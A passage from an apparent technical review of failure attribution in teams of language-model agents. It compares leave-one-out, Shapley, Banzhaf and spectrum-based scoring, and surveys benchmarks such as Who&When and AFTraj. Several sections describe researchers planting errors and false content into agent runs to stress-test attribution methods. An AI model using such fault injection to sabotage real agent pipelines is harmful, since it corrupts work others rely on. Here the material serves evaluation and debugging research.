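A full table with one run per combination therefore needs fewer runs than the leave-one-out test and is more precise. But the two designs measure different effects. If the pipeline fails only when all seven components are original, replacing any of them prevents the failure, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. Each component's Banzhaf value is only 1/64, far too small to detect with 128 runs. Leave-one-out is better for finding what would have prevented this failure, provided the failure is not overdetermined.

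For larger teams, the engineer can test a random sample of combinations and compare averages in the same way. Wang and Jia (2022) developed this method in *Data Banzhaf* to measure how much each item of training data contributes to a model. They proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of runs needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of components. They also showed that no other semivalue, including the Shapley value, can be estimated by comparing averages in this way.

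A deep team can require more computation than its size suggests. Chen, Sun and colleagues drew four alternative messages for the first agent in several teams and tested whether two separate sets of reruns ranked them in the same order. With two continuations per message in each set, the rank correlation was 0.64 in a team of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The opening message affected the result much less in the longer chain. Their formula implies that each set would need roughly 65 continuations per message to reach a correlation of 0.5 in that chain.

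### How noise affects the rankings

Plurality depends on ties in the worst class, and noise in the measured failure rates can break them. Suppose the three failing combinations of the briefing pipeline, {C,R}, {C,W} and {C,R,W}, each fail 90 per cent of the time and the others rarely fail. With the true rates, the three tie for worst and plurality picks C. An engineer who runs each combination 20 times will often get three different results, such as 19, 18 and 17 failures, and plurality then selects every member of the worst combination. With 20 runs per combination, C is always selected, but it is selected alone only 14 per cent of the time. More runs would make exact ties rarer.

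A threshold solves the problem here. If the engineer counts a combination as failing when more than half of its runs fail, each of these three has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misclassified. All three are then back in the same class, and C alone has the highest count. A threshold works less well when a combination's true failure rate is close to it, because chance then decides which class the combination is put in.

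The engineer can also avoid classes and rank the components by their Banzhaf values. In a complete pass/fail table, this gives the same order as plurality, and Wang and Jia proved that it is the semivalue ranking most resistant to noise. They consider two components i and j where, at every size of combination, having i instead of j raises the average score by at least some fixed amount. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the scores that can reverse the order of such a pair.

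The safety margin of the Shapley value is 3.7 times that of leave-one-out with seven components and 5.8 times with ten. For the Banzhaf value, the ratios are 5.7 and 16. Errors do the most damage where a rule puts the most weight. To compare two components, leave-one-out uses only the two runs that each lack one of them, the Shapley value relies heavily on very small and very large combinations, and the Banzhaf value weights all combinations equally.

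In an experiment with training images, Wang and Jia repeated the training five times and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, 0.04 for the Shapley value and about zero for leave-one-out. The Banzhaf value should help much less with a team of seven agents, where its margin is only about one and a half times the Shapley value's.

The theorem covers the worst possible errors, which may differ from the random variation of real agents. It also applies only when one component is ahead of another at every size of combination. In the earlier example with seven components, checker A was ahead of checker B in groups of one but behind in pairs, so neither the theorem nor a more stable ranking would determine which checker to blame.

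## What can be inferred from logs of repeated runs?

Engineers often cannot replace a component or restart a run from the middle, for example because the agents belong to another company. They may then have only logs of passed and failed runs. The standard way to use such records in software engineering is spectrum-based fault localisation. Engineers run many tests on a program, record which lines of code each test executed and whether it passed, and rank the lines by how strongly their execution is associated with failure. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as widely studied but of limited practical effectiveness on ordinary software. In a team of agents, engineers can rank agents, tools or single actions instead of lines of code.

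### A graded form of the joint method

Few items in a real log are in every failed run and in no passed run, as Mill's joint method requires. Spectrum formulas measure how close each item comes. Let T be the number of failed runs, f the number of failed runs that contain the item, and p the number of passed runs that contain it. Two common formulas are

Kulczynski2 = ½ × [f/T + f/(f + p)]

Ochiai = f / √(T × (f + p)).

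Kulczynski2 and Ochiai both combine the share of failures that contain the item, f/T, with the share of the item's runs that failed, f/(f + p). Kulczynski2 is the average of the two shares, and Ochiai is the square root of their product. Either score reaches 1 only if the item appears in every failed run and in no successful run, as the joint method requires.

Suppose a team has run ten times and failed six times. A planner took part in all ten runs. A searcher took part in five of the failed runs and none of the successful ones.

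| Component | Failed runs (f) | Passed runs (p) | f/T | f/(f + p) | Kulczynski2 | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Searcher | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A raw count of failed runs ranks the planner above the searcher, 6 to 5, but both formulas rank the searcher first. Anything present in all ten runs would get the same scores as the planner, even a tool that only records the time, so those scores are not evidence that the planner caused failures. They don't rule it out as a cause either, because every run included it.

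The evidence against the searcher is weaker than 0.92 may suggest. If its five appearances had nothing to do with the outcome, all five would still fall among the six failures 2.4 per cent of the time (6 of the 252 ways to choose five runs from ten). That is fairly strong evidence if the engineer suspected the searcher beforehand. But a log can contain dozens of different actions, and if 40 irrelevant ones each appeared in five runs, we should expect about one of them to appear only in failed runs.

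Kulczynski2 and Ochiai score rare actions differently. An action that appears once, in a failed run, scores 0.58 on Kulczynski2 and 0.41 on Ochiai. An action that appears in three failed and two passed runs scores 0.55 on both, so only Kulczynski2 ranks the one-off action above it.

Both formulas can also go wrong when different runs fail for different reasons, which Mill called plurality of causes. Suppose a bad search caused three of the six failures and a bad calculation caused the other three, and neither mistake occurred in a passed run. Each mistake scores 0.75 on Kulczynski2 and 0.71 on Ochiai, so the planner ranks first on both. *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, by Liblit, Naik and colleagues, presents a method for programs with several undiagnosed bugs. It takes the failure rate among runs where an item occurred and subtracts the failure rate among all runs that reached the point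 where it could have occurred. If all ten runs reached that point, each mistake scores 100 − 60 = 40 percentage points and the planner scores 60 − 60 = 0.

### Why a raw count is fair in a complete table

The plurality rule is a raw count of failures, and yet it works on a complete pass/fail table. The reason is that each component is in exactly half of the 2ⁿ combinations, so f + p is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for all of them. If m is a component's membership count, the formulas become

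Kulczynski2 = m × ½ × (1/T + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹)

Ochiai = m / √(T × 2ⁿ⁻¹).

Each formula equals m times a number that is the same for every component, so both rank the components exactly as plurality does. In the briefing pipeline, C scores 0.88 on Kulczynski2 and 0.87 on Ochiai, and R and W score 0.58 on both.

In logged runs, the team itself decides which components take part, so some are active far more often than others, and a raw count is biased toward them. The theorem behind plurality also assumes a complete ranking, which a set of logs does not provide.

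Absence also means something different in a log than in the failure table, where a trusted substitute does the absent component's job. A component is absent from a logged run if it was never called, and its job may not have been done at all. The searcher's score therefore compares runs that had a search with runs that had none, which is weak evidence about whether a better searcher would have helped.

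Logs of the briefing pipeline would not distinguish between R, W and C, because all three take part in every briefing and so always get the same score. *SemLoc* (2026) describes this problem in ordinary programs, where passing and failing tests often execute the same lines in the same order if the fault is a wrong constant. The engineer has to count specific actions instead, such as "R copies last year's figure", and decide when actions in different runs count as the same.

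### FAMAS

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, automated this for teams of language-model agents. Their method, FAMAS, needs to run the whole task again, but it doesn't replace any component or restore any intermediate state. It has four steps:

1. Run the failed task 20 more times with the same system, which gives 21 logs including the original.
2. Have a language model read each log in pieces and turn it into triples of agent, action and resulting state.
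3. Group the triples by agent and merge those with the same meaning, so that two differently worded searches count as one item.
4. Score the triples and name the one with the highest score.

In one example, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. The web agent used a poor search query at step 3 and again at step 21, after the team had made a new plan. A language model used to judge the log attributed the failure to step 11, where a file-reading tool had returned an error message. Among the reruns, the failed ones often contained the same poor search, while the successful ones typically used a better one.

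The score of a triple is

α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ).

- K is Kulczynski2 with a discount for repetition. A run in which the triple occurs r times counts as 0.9ʳ⁻¹ instead of 1.
- α is 1 + log(r)/log(1/0.9), where r is the number of times the triple occurs in the original failed run.
- β is the triple's share of everything the agent did in all the runs.
- γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the triple.

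Ge and colleagues added β and γ so that busy agents would not crowd out agents that seldom act. They added α to pick out a mistake that an agent repeats, like the poor search.

Only K depends on which reruns passed, and α can easily outweigh it. A triple that occurs twice in the failed run has an α of 7.6, whereas K is at most 1 and the product of the last two factors is at most 4. Suppose that in the ten-run example the planner writes two plans in every run, the searcher searches once in each of its runs, and neither does anything else. If step 3 merges all the plans into one triple, the planner scores 7.6 × 0.80 × 4 ≈ 24 and the searcher scores 0.92 × 4 ≈ 3.7. FAMAS would then pick the planner, as the raw count did. Plans that lead to different states count as different triples, so this should be less common in practice.

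Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on the 184 failures in the Who&When dataset, where experts had marked the responsible agent and action. FAMAS identified the right agent in 106 cases and the right action in 54.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Best result from a language-model judge | 54.6 | 19.7 |
| Tarantula | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Jaccard or DStar | 53.3 | 20.7 |
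| Kulczynski2 | 54.3 | 21.2 |
| Ochiai | 54.3 | 21.7 |
| FAMAS | 57.6 | 29.3 |

The judge was GPT-4o. Its two best results came from different prompts, both of which included the correct answer to the task. The researchers applied three other standard spectrum formulas, Tarantula, Jaccard and DStar, to the same triples.

Tarantula's result comes largely from ties. Its score for an item is the share of failed runs with the item, divided by the sum of that share and the share of passed runs with the item. Any item that appears only in failed runs therefore scores exactly 1, whether it was in one failed run or all of them. Ge and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right triple came first without a tie. If all the runs failed, the share of passed runs is 0/0 and the formula is undefined, which they give as the main reason for Tarantula's low accuracy. The 2 per cent figure is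 therefore weak evidence of how useful Tarantula would be to an engineer willing to inspect a group of tied items.

Kulczynski2 and Ochiai still produce a ranking when every run fails, but it is just the order of the raw counts. Repeated runs often all fail. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 2,286 model-task pairs, with three runs each. All three runs failed in 65 per cent of the pairs, and only 22.5 per cent had both a success and a failure.

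FAMAS's advantage comes mostly from long logs. On the 126 failures of automatically designed teams, whose logs have at most about ten steps, it identified the right action in 23.8 per cent of cases, compared with 19.1 per cent for random choice. Always choosing the first step would score 15.9 per cent on these logs, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). On the 58 longer logs from a hand-built team, FAMAS scored 41.4 per cent and random choice 4.2 per cent. Part of that gap may come from merging triples. The poor search at steps 3 and 21 counts as a single triple, which is an easier target than the exact step number the language-model judges had to give.

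In tests of the formula's individual parts, plain Kulczynski2 got 39 actions right. The full formula got 54 right, but only 43 without its two repetition terms. Using 5 reruns instead of 20 lowered the average only to 46. Much of the improvement over the standard formulas therefore seems to come from taking into account what an agent kept doing in the failed run, and less from comparing that run with others.

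A diagnosis took about 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent on reruns and turning logs into triples. The short logs took 38 minutes each, and the long ones took 248. *TrajAudit* (2026) objects that the triples leave out agents' written reasoning, which it considers a key sign of failure in coding agents.

### When difficulty looks like guilt

Even with unlimited logs, an item can be correlated with failure without causing it, because something else influences both. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose an orchestrator calls the searcher on 20 of 100 easy tasks and 80 of 100 hard ones. Easy tasks fail 10 per cent of the time and hard ones 60 per cent, with or without the searcher. In the combined logs, 50 of the 100 runs with the searcher fail and only 20 of the 100 without it, although the searcher has no effect.

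*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 tasks, and found that the relation between run length and failure depended on which runs were compared. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 63 per cent of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The first comparison alone therefore doesn't establish that long runs cause failure, or even that they are a warning of it. The second comparison is also confounded, because stronger agents may work in longer runs. Each agent attempted each task only once, so it is impossible to compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task.

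*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used repeated attempts to hold both the model and the task fixed. It measured how often a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor based only on how often each model failed at each task scored 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 when comparing runs of the same model on the same task. A predictor using the first five turns of each run scored 0.69 overall and 0.54 on the same-task comparison. The early turns therefore helped predict failure mostly by indicating which tasks were hard.

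FAMAS avoids this kind of confounding because it reruns one task with one system, but confounding can still arise when a team calls an agent because something has already gone wrong. Suppose a team has a repair agent for tool errors, and 100 runs of the same task turn out as follows.

| What happened | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error, repair agent called | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Tool error, repair agent not called | 10 | 9 (90%) |
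| No tool error, repair agent not called | 60 | 6 (10%) |

Runs with the repair agent fail 70 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent (15 of 70) for runs without it, so any of the formulas above would flag it as a possible cause. Yet among runs with a tool error, the failure rate is lower with the repair agent. The engineer can see this only by comparing runs that were in the same situation when the team decided whether to call the agent. Even this comparison may be biased, because the team may have called the agent for the errors that looked easiest to repair.

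Researchers have made such adjustments for ordinary programs. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022), a review of this work, reports that causal methods improved fault localisation on average. It credits Baah, Podgurski and Harrold with showing that these methods can reduce confounding bias in the scores. The methods need runs both with and without the item in each situation, a condition called positivity. If the team had called the repair agent after all 40 tool errors, the logs would contain no errors without a repair call to compare against, however detailed they were. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally, from 90 studies, that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence.

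Lee argues that chance variation between runs of the same model on the same task is enough to support a causal conclusion. For each task, he listed the tools that most successful runs by other model families had used. In 488 model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, overlap with this list was on average 0.06 higher for the successful runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee assumes that the randomness in a run is unrelated to how the run would have turned out, and concludes that departing from the usual tools causes failure.

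The assumption makes the runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't isolate the choice of tools, because the same randomness affects everything the model writes. A model that misreads a file early on may then need unusual tools to recover. Lee found no detectable difference in overlap during the first half of the runs. He attributes this to gradual drift, but we would also expect it if unusual tools were a response to earlier trouble.

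### Adding interventions to the counts

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind FAMAS, combines counting with changes to the system. Its method, SkillMorph, is meant to repair a coding agent's "skills", which are packages of written instructions, scripts and reference material. SkillMorph runs each task three times, ranks actions with Ochiai, and rewrites the instructions that may have led to the most suspicious actions. Then it runs the tasks again.

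SkillMorph changes what counts as evidence in two ways. First, it counts an action as evidence of failure if the action introduced an error that the agent later repaired, because the agent might not repair it in another run. It uses a language model to identify these actions. FAMAS instead treats every action in a passed run as evidence in that action's favour.

The second uses the rewriting as an experiment. If an action was in "before" failure-evidence runs in the previous round and "now" such runs in the current one, SkillMorph multiplies the current count by

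2 × (now + 1) / (now + before + 2).

When a count rises from 0 to 3 between rounds, the 3 is adjusted up to 4.8. When a count falls from 3 to 1, the 1 is adjusted down to 0.67. Only the instructions changed between rounds, so an increase may mean that the last rewrite of them did harm, but with three runs per task it may also be chance.

The share of successful runs rose from 75.4 to 92.2 per cent on 490 software tasks that SkillMorph had not used for its revisions. Without information from earlier rounds, the share was 89.9 per cent. Ge and colleagues did not test a version without the Ochiai ranking, so the improvement is better evidence that the whole procedure works than that the ranking finds true causes.

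An engineer who can save and restore runs can deal with confounding more directly. For the repair agent, this means saving the run just after a tool error and continuing it several times with the agent and several times without, so that both sets of continuations have the same history. Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method that redraws single steps, makes such comparisons. The engineer can use the log counts to choose which steps to test, which reduces the number of runs needed. Testing all 50 steps of a run with 20 continuations each takes 1,000 partial runs, while testing only the three most suspicious takes 60 but leaves out any cause that the counts rank fourth or lower.

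Such tests also require a task that is neither too hard nor too easy. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from successive points in a failed run and looks for the step where it drops. If a task nearly always fails, the chance is close to zero from the start and no step can lower it much. If a task nearly always succeeds, the estimated chance stays high until late in a failed run. Of 150 tasks with eight runs each, only 21 had between two and six successes, and the study took all its failed runs from those.

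## What have tests on teams of language models found?

In most published tests of failure attribution, a model reads the log of one failed run and names an agent and a step, and the researchers compare its answer with a label. These tests do not build a failure table. The best-known dataset is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three annotators spent many hours reading the logs and marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, and they were uncertain about some of the labels.

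In tests by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Ge and colleagues got about the same step accuracy by choosing steps at random.

### Scores since 2025

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model to find the decisive mistake in a log. In the all-at-once method, they gave the model the whole log. In the step-by-step method, they showed it one step at a time until it reported the mistake. In the binary search method, they repeatedly asked it which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

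In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated all three with newer models and added their own method. DeFA first has a model work out which earlier steps each step drew content from. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses one step. In one run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, an assistant compared it with another ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and the count at step 19 was five films instead of six. Because the ranking from step 12 included the film, DeFA picked step 16, as the annotators had.

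The results on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were as follows.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) | Within one step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5 | 14.7 | 46.2 | 72.8 |
| Step-by-step | 45.7 | 22.3 | 41.8 | 60.9 |
| Binary search | 60.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 | 64.7 |
| DeFA | 68.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 69.0 |

With another model, GLM-5.2, DeFA reached 72.3 per cent for agents and 52.7 per cent for steps, which are among the strongest results on this dataset.

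DeFA helps mostly in choosing between neighbouring steps. When answers within three steps of the label were counted as correct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better by reading the whole log at once, although DeFA kept a small lead with GLM-5.2. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA. The all-at-once answers were exactly one step away from the label in 31.5 per cent of cases, twice as often as they were right. The model may have miscounted the steps, or attributed the failure to an instruction when the annotators attributed it to the agent that followed the instruction.

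Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful, in a way that didn't depend on anyone's labels. They gave the diagnoses to a program that revises an agent's written instructions after failures. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual procedure.

Other researchers have trained models to attribute failures. *AgenTracer* produced labelled failures by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults, then used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. This model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it reads a log. They report that it beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 percentage points on Who&When's short logs and 9.19 on its long ones.

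The logs limit what any of these methods can do. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from the logs, which record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems and includes the agents' inputs and a runnable copy of each system. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the share of failures attributed to the correct step fell from 30 to 17 per cent, and the share attributed to the correct agent fell from 66 to 54 per cent.

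Letting a model test its hypotheses by rerunning the system helped much less. It raised the share of failures for which the model identified the correct step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about six more of the 220 failures. Chen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher on both versions.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the need for annotators. It exactly replayed the first part of a successful run, planted an error at the next step and let the system continue. This produced 12,326 failures on tasks with text, images and video. The failed and successful runs are identical up to the planted error, so comparing them applies Mill's method of difference to a single step. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA found up to 80.3 per cent of the planted errors and identified the right agent in up to 85.4 per cent of the runs where that was scored. *CoEvo-RSI*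 (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

### Which mistake is the decisive one?

A high score on Who&When means that a method agrees with the benchmark's definition of the cause, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would lead to success if every later step were then correct. In the briefing pipeline, that mistake is R's wrong figure, but C is the only agent whose replacement alone prevents the failure.

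Taken literally, the definition always selects the first mistake in the run. Every step before that mistake is correct, and the definition assumes that every step after its correction is correct too. The corrected run therefore succeeds whenever the task is possible, even if the mistake was harmless. The annotators presumably used more judgement, but Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 mistakes per failed run, so the label will often depend on which mistakes an annotator considers serious.

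Researchers who use these datasets also describe the label differently. Jin and colleagues say they follow Who&When, but in their version the system runs again from the corrected step, and the correction counts only if that run succeeds. Correcting R is therefore not enough in the pipeline, because W would get the date wrong again and C would miss it. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, which in the pipeline is C's step.

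| Source of the rule | What it assumes or looks for | Component it names |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Later steps are correct after the correction | R |
| Jin and colleagues | The system runs again after the correction | C |
| *CoEvo-RSI* | The point at which recovery becomes impossible | C |
| Chen and colleagues | The missed check, if a later component had to catch the error | C |
| Leave-one-out test | All other components stay in their original version | C |

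For the same run, a leave-one-out test that identifies C would therefore be scored as wrong on Who&When and right on TraceElephant. A method based on replacement may score badly on Who&When because it is poor at finding causes or because it is good at finding a different kind of cause. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, but labelling the same runs under both rules would.

The label is also uncertain, because annotators sometimes disagree. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement before the cases were discussed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. To account for such disagreement, In and colleagues keep several experts' answers and reasons for each failure and compare a method's answers with all of them.

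### Planted errors can be too easy to recognise

Researchers who plant an error in a run know where the failure began, but the error may look different from the mistakes that agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 Who&When Pro runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 read the complete ALFAgent runs and found the error in 58.8 and 57.2 per cent of them, respectively.

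In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. Recognising the mistake should require an earlier step, which shows that the book is missing, but the classifier picked the right step without that earlier one. Xu and Gao could not determine whether the text of such steps makes the mistake obvious or contains traces of how someone planted it. Either way, the test doesn't require the comparison an engineer would need in the briefing pipeline, where they could spot R's wrong figure only by checking the source.

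Another clue in ALFAgent's logs is that the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, because the log includes no reasoning once the run resumes. Xu and Gao trained four models on these labels, which then found 99.7 to 100 per cent of the errors in runs they had not seen. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of the two models without this training, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, fell by at most 9 points.

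A dataset called AFTraj has both planted and natural failures, so it allows a direct comparison.

| Method | All 163 runs (%) | Natural failures, 55 runs (%) | Planted errors, 108 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| Classifier trained on a model's activations | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |

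The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the test's mix of planted and natural errors. The classifier trained on activations ranks first overall, but it would drop below DeepSeek V4 Pro if the share of runs with planted errors fell from 66 per cent to below 63 per cent. Some of the difference between results on planted and natural errors may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test has a planted error. But when Xu and Gao looked only at tasks where agents use tools or act in an environment, the words of a turn still helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones.

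These findings make the high scores on Who&When Pro less impressive. DeFA uses prompts and isn't trained on the labels, but planted errors may still be easier for it to find. AgenTracer reports its gains on Who&When, where the failures are natural, so signs of planting in the test runs can't explain them.

In a third dataset, Aegis, the task is to name every faulty agent instead of one, which suits failures with several causes. Its usual score, micro-F1, combines the share of named agents that are faulty with the share of faulty agents that are named. Xu and Gao found that naming every agent scores 49.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. When only the exact set of faulty agents counts as correct, naming every agent scores 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7 per cent. The choice of score matters for any rule that can select several components. In a three-way tie, for example,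 plurality names every component, and micro-F1 penalises that very little.

### A Shapley value multiplied by a simulated gain

Few of these methods use game theory. One that does is by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. They give each agent the score

Shapley value × (simulated outcome if the agent behaves normally − actual outcome),

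with a further factor of 0 or 1 that depends on a threshold for success. A separate procedure then ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. On Who&When and a second dataset, TRAIL, the method found up to 36.2 per cent of the decisive steps. That was a large improvement at the time, although binary search with a 2026 model, Qwen3.8-Max, has since reached 37.5 per cent on Who&When without any causal theory.

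Multiplying the two quantities brings back a weakness that the Shapley value avoids. In the "either" case of overdetermination, each of the two faulty components has a Shapley value of 1/2, but correcting just one gains nothing, so both score 1/2 × 0 = 0 and the method identifies neither. In the briefing pipeline, C scores 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 and R and W score 0, so the method singles out C, as leave-one-out does by itself. The Shapley value can affect the ranking only among agents whose correction alone would help.

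A more basic problem is that the arrows in the causal graph point the wrong way. Ma and colleagues draw an arrow from each step to the steps that use its output, then reverse all the arrows to get what they call the performance causal graph. But in their own example, where agent A passes bad data to agent B and B's analysis fails, they call A's performance the root cause of B's. The causal arrow should therefore run from A to B, in the same direction as the data. Reversing it in the briefing pipeline would make C's missed check a cause of the wrong figure that R had already copied.

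The equation that Ma and colleagues use for an agent's performance makes sense only with the original arrows, because it depends on the quality of the input from the agent's "parents" in the graph. After the reversal, an agent's parents are the agents that receive its output, and they supply no input to it. One could defend the reversed arrows as a search order, from the visible failure back to its source, but they still wouldn't fit the equation.

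The method also simulates its interventions. It estimates what would have happened if an agent or a step had been correct, without rerunning the system. Ma and colleagues report that the resulting suggestions raised task success by 22.4 per cent on average, but they describe this validation as counterfactual simulation too. Rerunning the system, as Causal Agent Replay does, would provide much stronger evidence, because an error in the simulation can affect both the diagnosis and its test.

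### Why leave-one-out disagrees even when agents work separately

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu compare exact Shapley values with methods that need less computation. Three agents work separately on parts of a medical question, and a judge model scores their combined answers against a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. For 50 cases, the researchers scored all seven non-empty combinations of agents and calculated each agent's Shapley value, which measures its share of the credit for the score rather than its share of the blame for a failure.

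| Method | Combinations scored | Rank correlation with Shapley | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Asking a model to divide the credit | 1 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| SLIC | 1 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

The researchers' own method, SLIC, needs only one run. For each criterion that the final answer meets, a model traces the relevant statement back through the messages to find which groups of agents were enough to produce it. SLIC drops any group that contains a smaller sufficient group and calculates the Shapley value from those that remain. In one worked example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either agent C alone or agents A and B together can supply it. C gets 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each.

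If the agents' contributions were separate, each agent would add the same number of points to every combination, so averaging over orders would change nothing and leave-one-out would match the Shapley value exactly. The correlation of 0.575 means that the contributions overlap in the score, even though the agents work independently. For example, one criterion is worth 7 points and requires recognising that certain ulcers may indicate leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Agents A and B both mention it. Removing either one loses no points, so leave-one-out gives each agent 0 points for this criterion, while the Shapley value gives each 3.5. This is the same as the "either" case, except that the methods assign credit instead of blame.

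In another case, the Shapley values for agents A, B and C are 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out effects are 0, 8 and 0. Overlap between the agents explains the difference better than cooperation, the explanation Jiang and colleagues give. If two agents had to cooperate to earn some points, removing either one would lose all of those points, so the leave-one-out effects would count them twice and add up to more than the total of 14. Here they add up to only 8. The figures fit if only B could earn 8 of the points and either A or B could earn the other 6.

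Inconsistent judging probably explains little of the gap. The judge scored a sample of 206 criteria three times and gave split verdicts on 22 per cent of them for at least one combination, but the researchers removed such criteria from the main comparison.

The correlation of 0.814 shows that SLIC can approximate the Shapley value from a single run, at least for three agents. With four agents, the correlation fell to 0.665, compared with 0.443 for leave-one-out. Both tests used the Shapley value as the reference answer, so the results don't show that leave-one-out is worse at finding which agent the team could do without. For that question, an effect of zero for A and B on the leishmaniasis criterion is correct, as long as only one is removed.

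### Small contributions and large failures

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether errors do the most damage when they come from the agents that contribute most. They built four workflows of five agents each, for summarising meetings, reasoning about tables, applying legal rules and giving medical advice. They calculated each agent's contribution with SLIC, then planted false content in one agent at a time and measured how much the score dropped. The average rank correlation between contributions and drops was 0.868 for medium and strong errors and 0.612 for weak ones. When they removed agents instead of planting errors, the average correlation was 0.810.

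The design makes high correlations somewhat easier to achieve. The last agent in every workflow only passes on what it receives, so it contributes nothing and removing it does not lower the score. Any sensible method would rank it at or near the bottom. Among the other agents, credit and the effect of removal sometimes differed clearly. In the medical workflow, the agent that decides on the next step and gives safety advice received 22 per cent of the credit, but its removal accounted for 78 per cent of the total drop in score.

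The largest disagreements came from two workflows designed as counterexamples. In one, several specialists work in parallel and a final agent merges and formats their answers. This agent adds almost no content, so it gets very little credit, but when the researchers deliberately disrupted it, the score collapsed. In the other, five agents work in a chain, and an attack on almost any of them lowered the score a lot.

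This is a serious limitation for failure attribution. SLIC measures which agents supplied the content of a particular answer, but the damage an agent can do also depends on its position. The checker, C, has nothing to correct and contributes no content when R and W make no mistakes, yet it belongs to every failing combination in the failed briefing. An engineer who used contributions in successful runs to decide which components to test would probably start with R and W.

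### Has anyone tested the plurality rule?

There seems to be no published test of the plurality rule on failures of language-model teams. One reason may be that the usual datasets provide one log for each failure, while the rule requires the outcomes of many combinations. The 50 medical cases have complete tables, but these are for assigning credit and cover only three agents. Jiang and colleagues compare their methods only with the Shapley value. FAMAS counts actions across failed and successful reruns, but it does not replace components.

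The closest evidence concerns lex-cel, which compares membership counts class by class and so always chooses from plurality's winners. *Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) used lex-cel to decide which inputs, or features, matter most to a prediction model, and compared it with SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value.

One of their examples has three features. The numbers give the quality of the predictions that the model makes with each combination.

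| Features used | Quality |
|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 10 |
| {2}, {3}, {2,3} | 7 |
| {1} | 0 |

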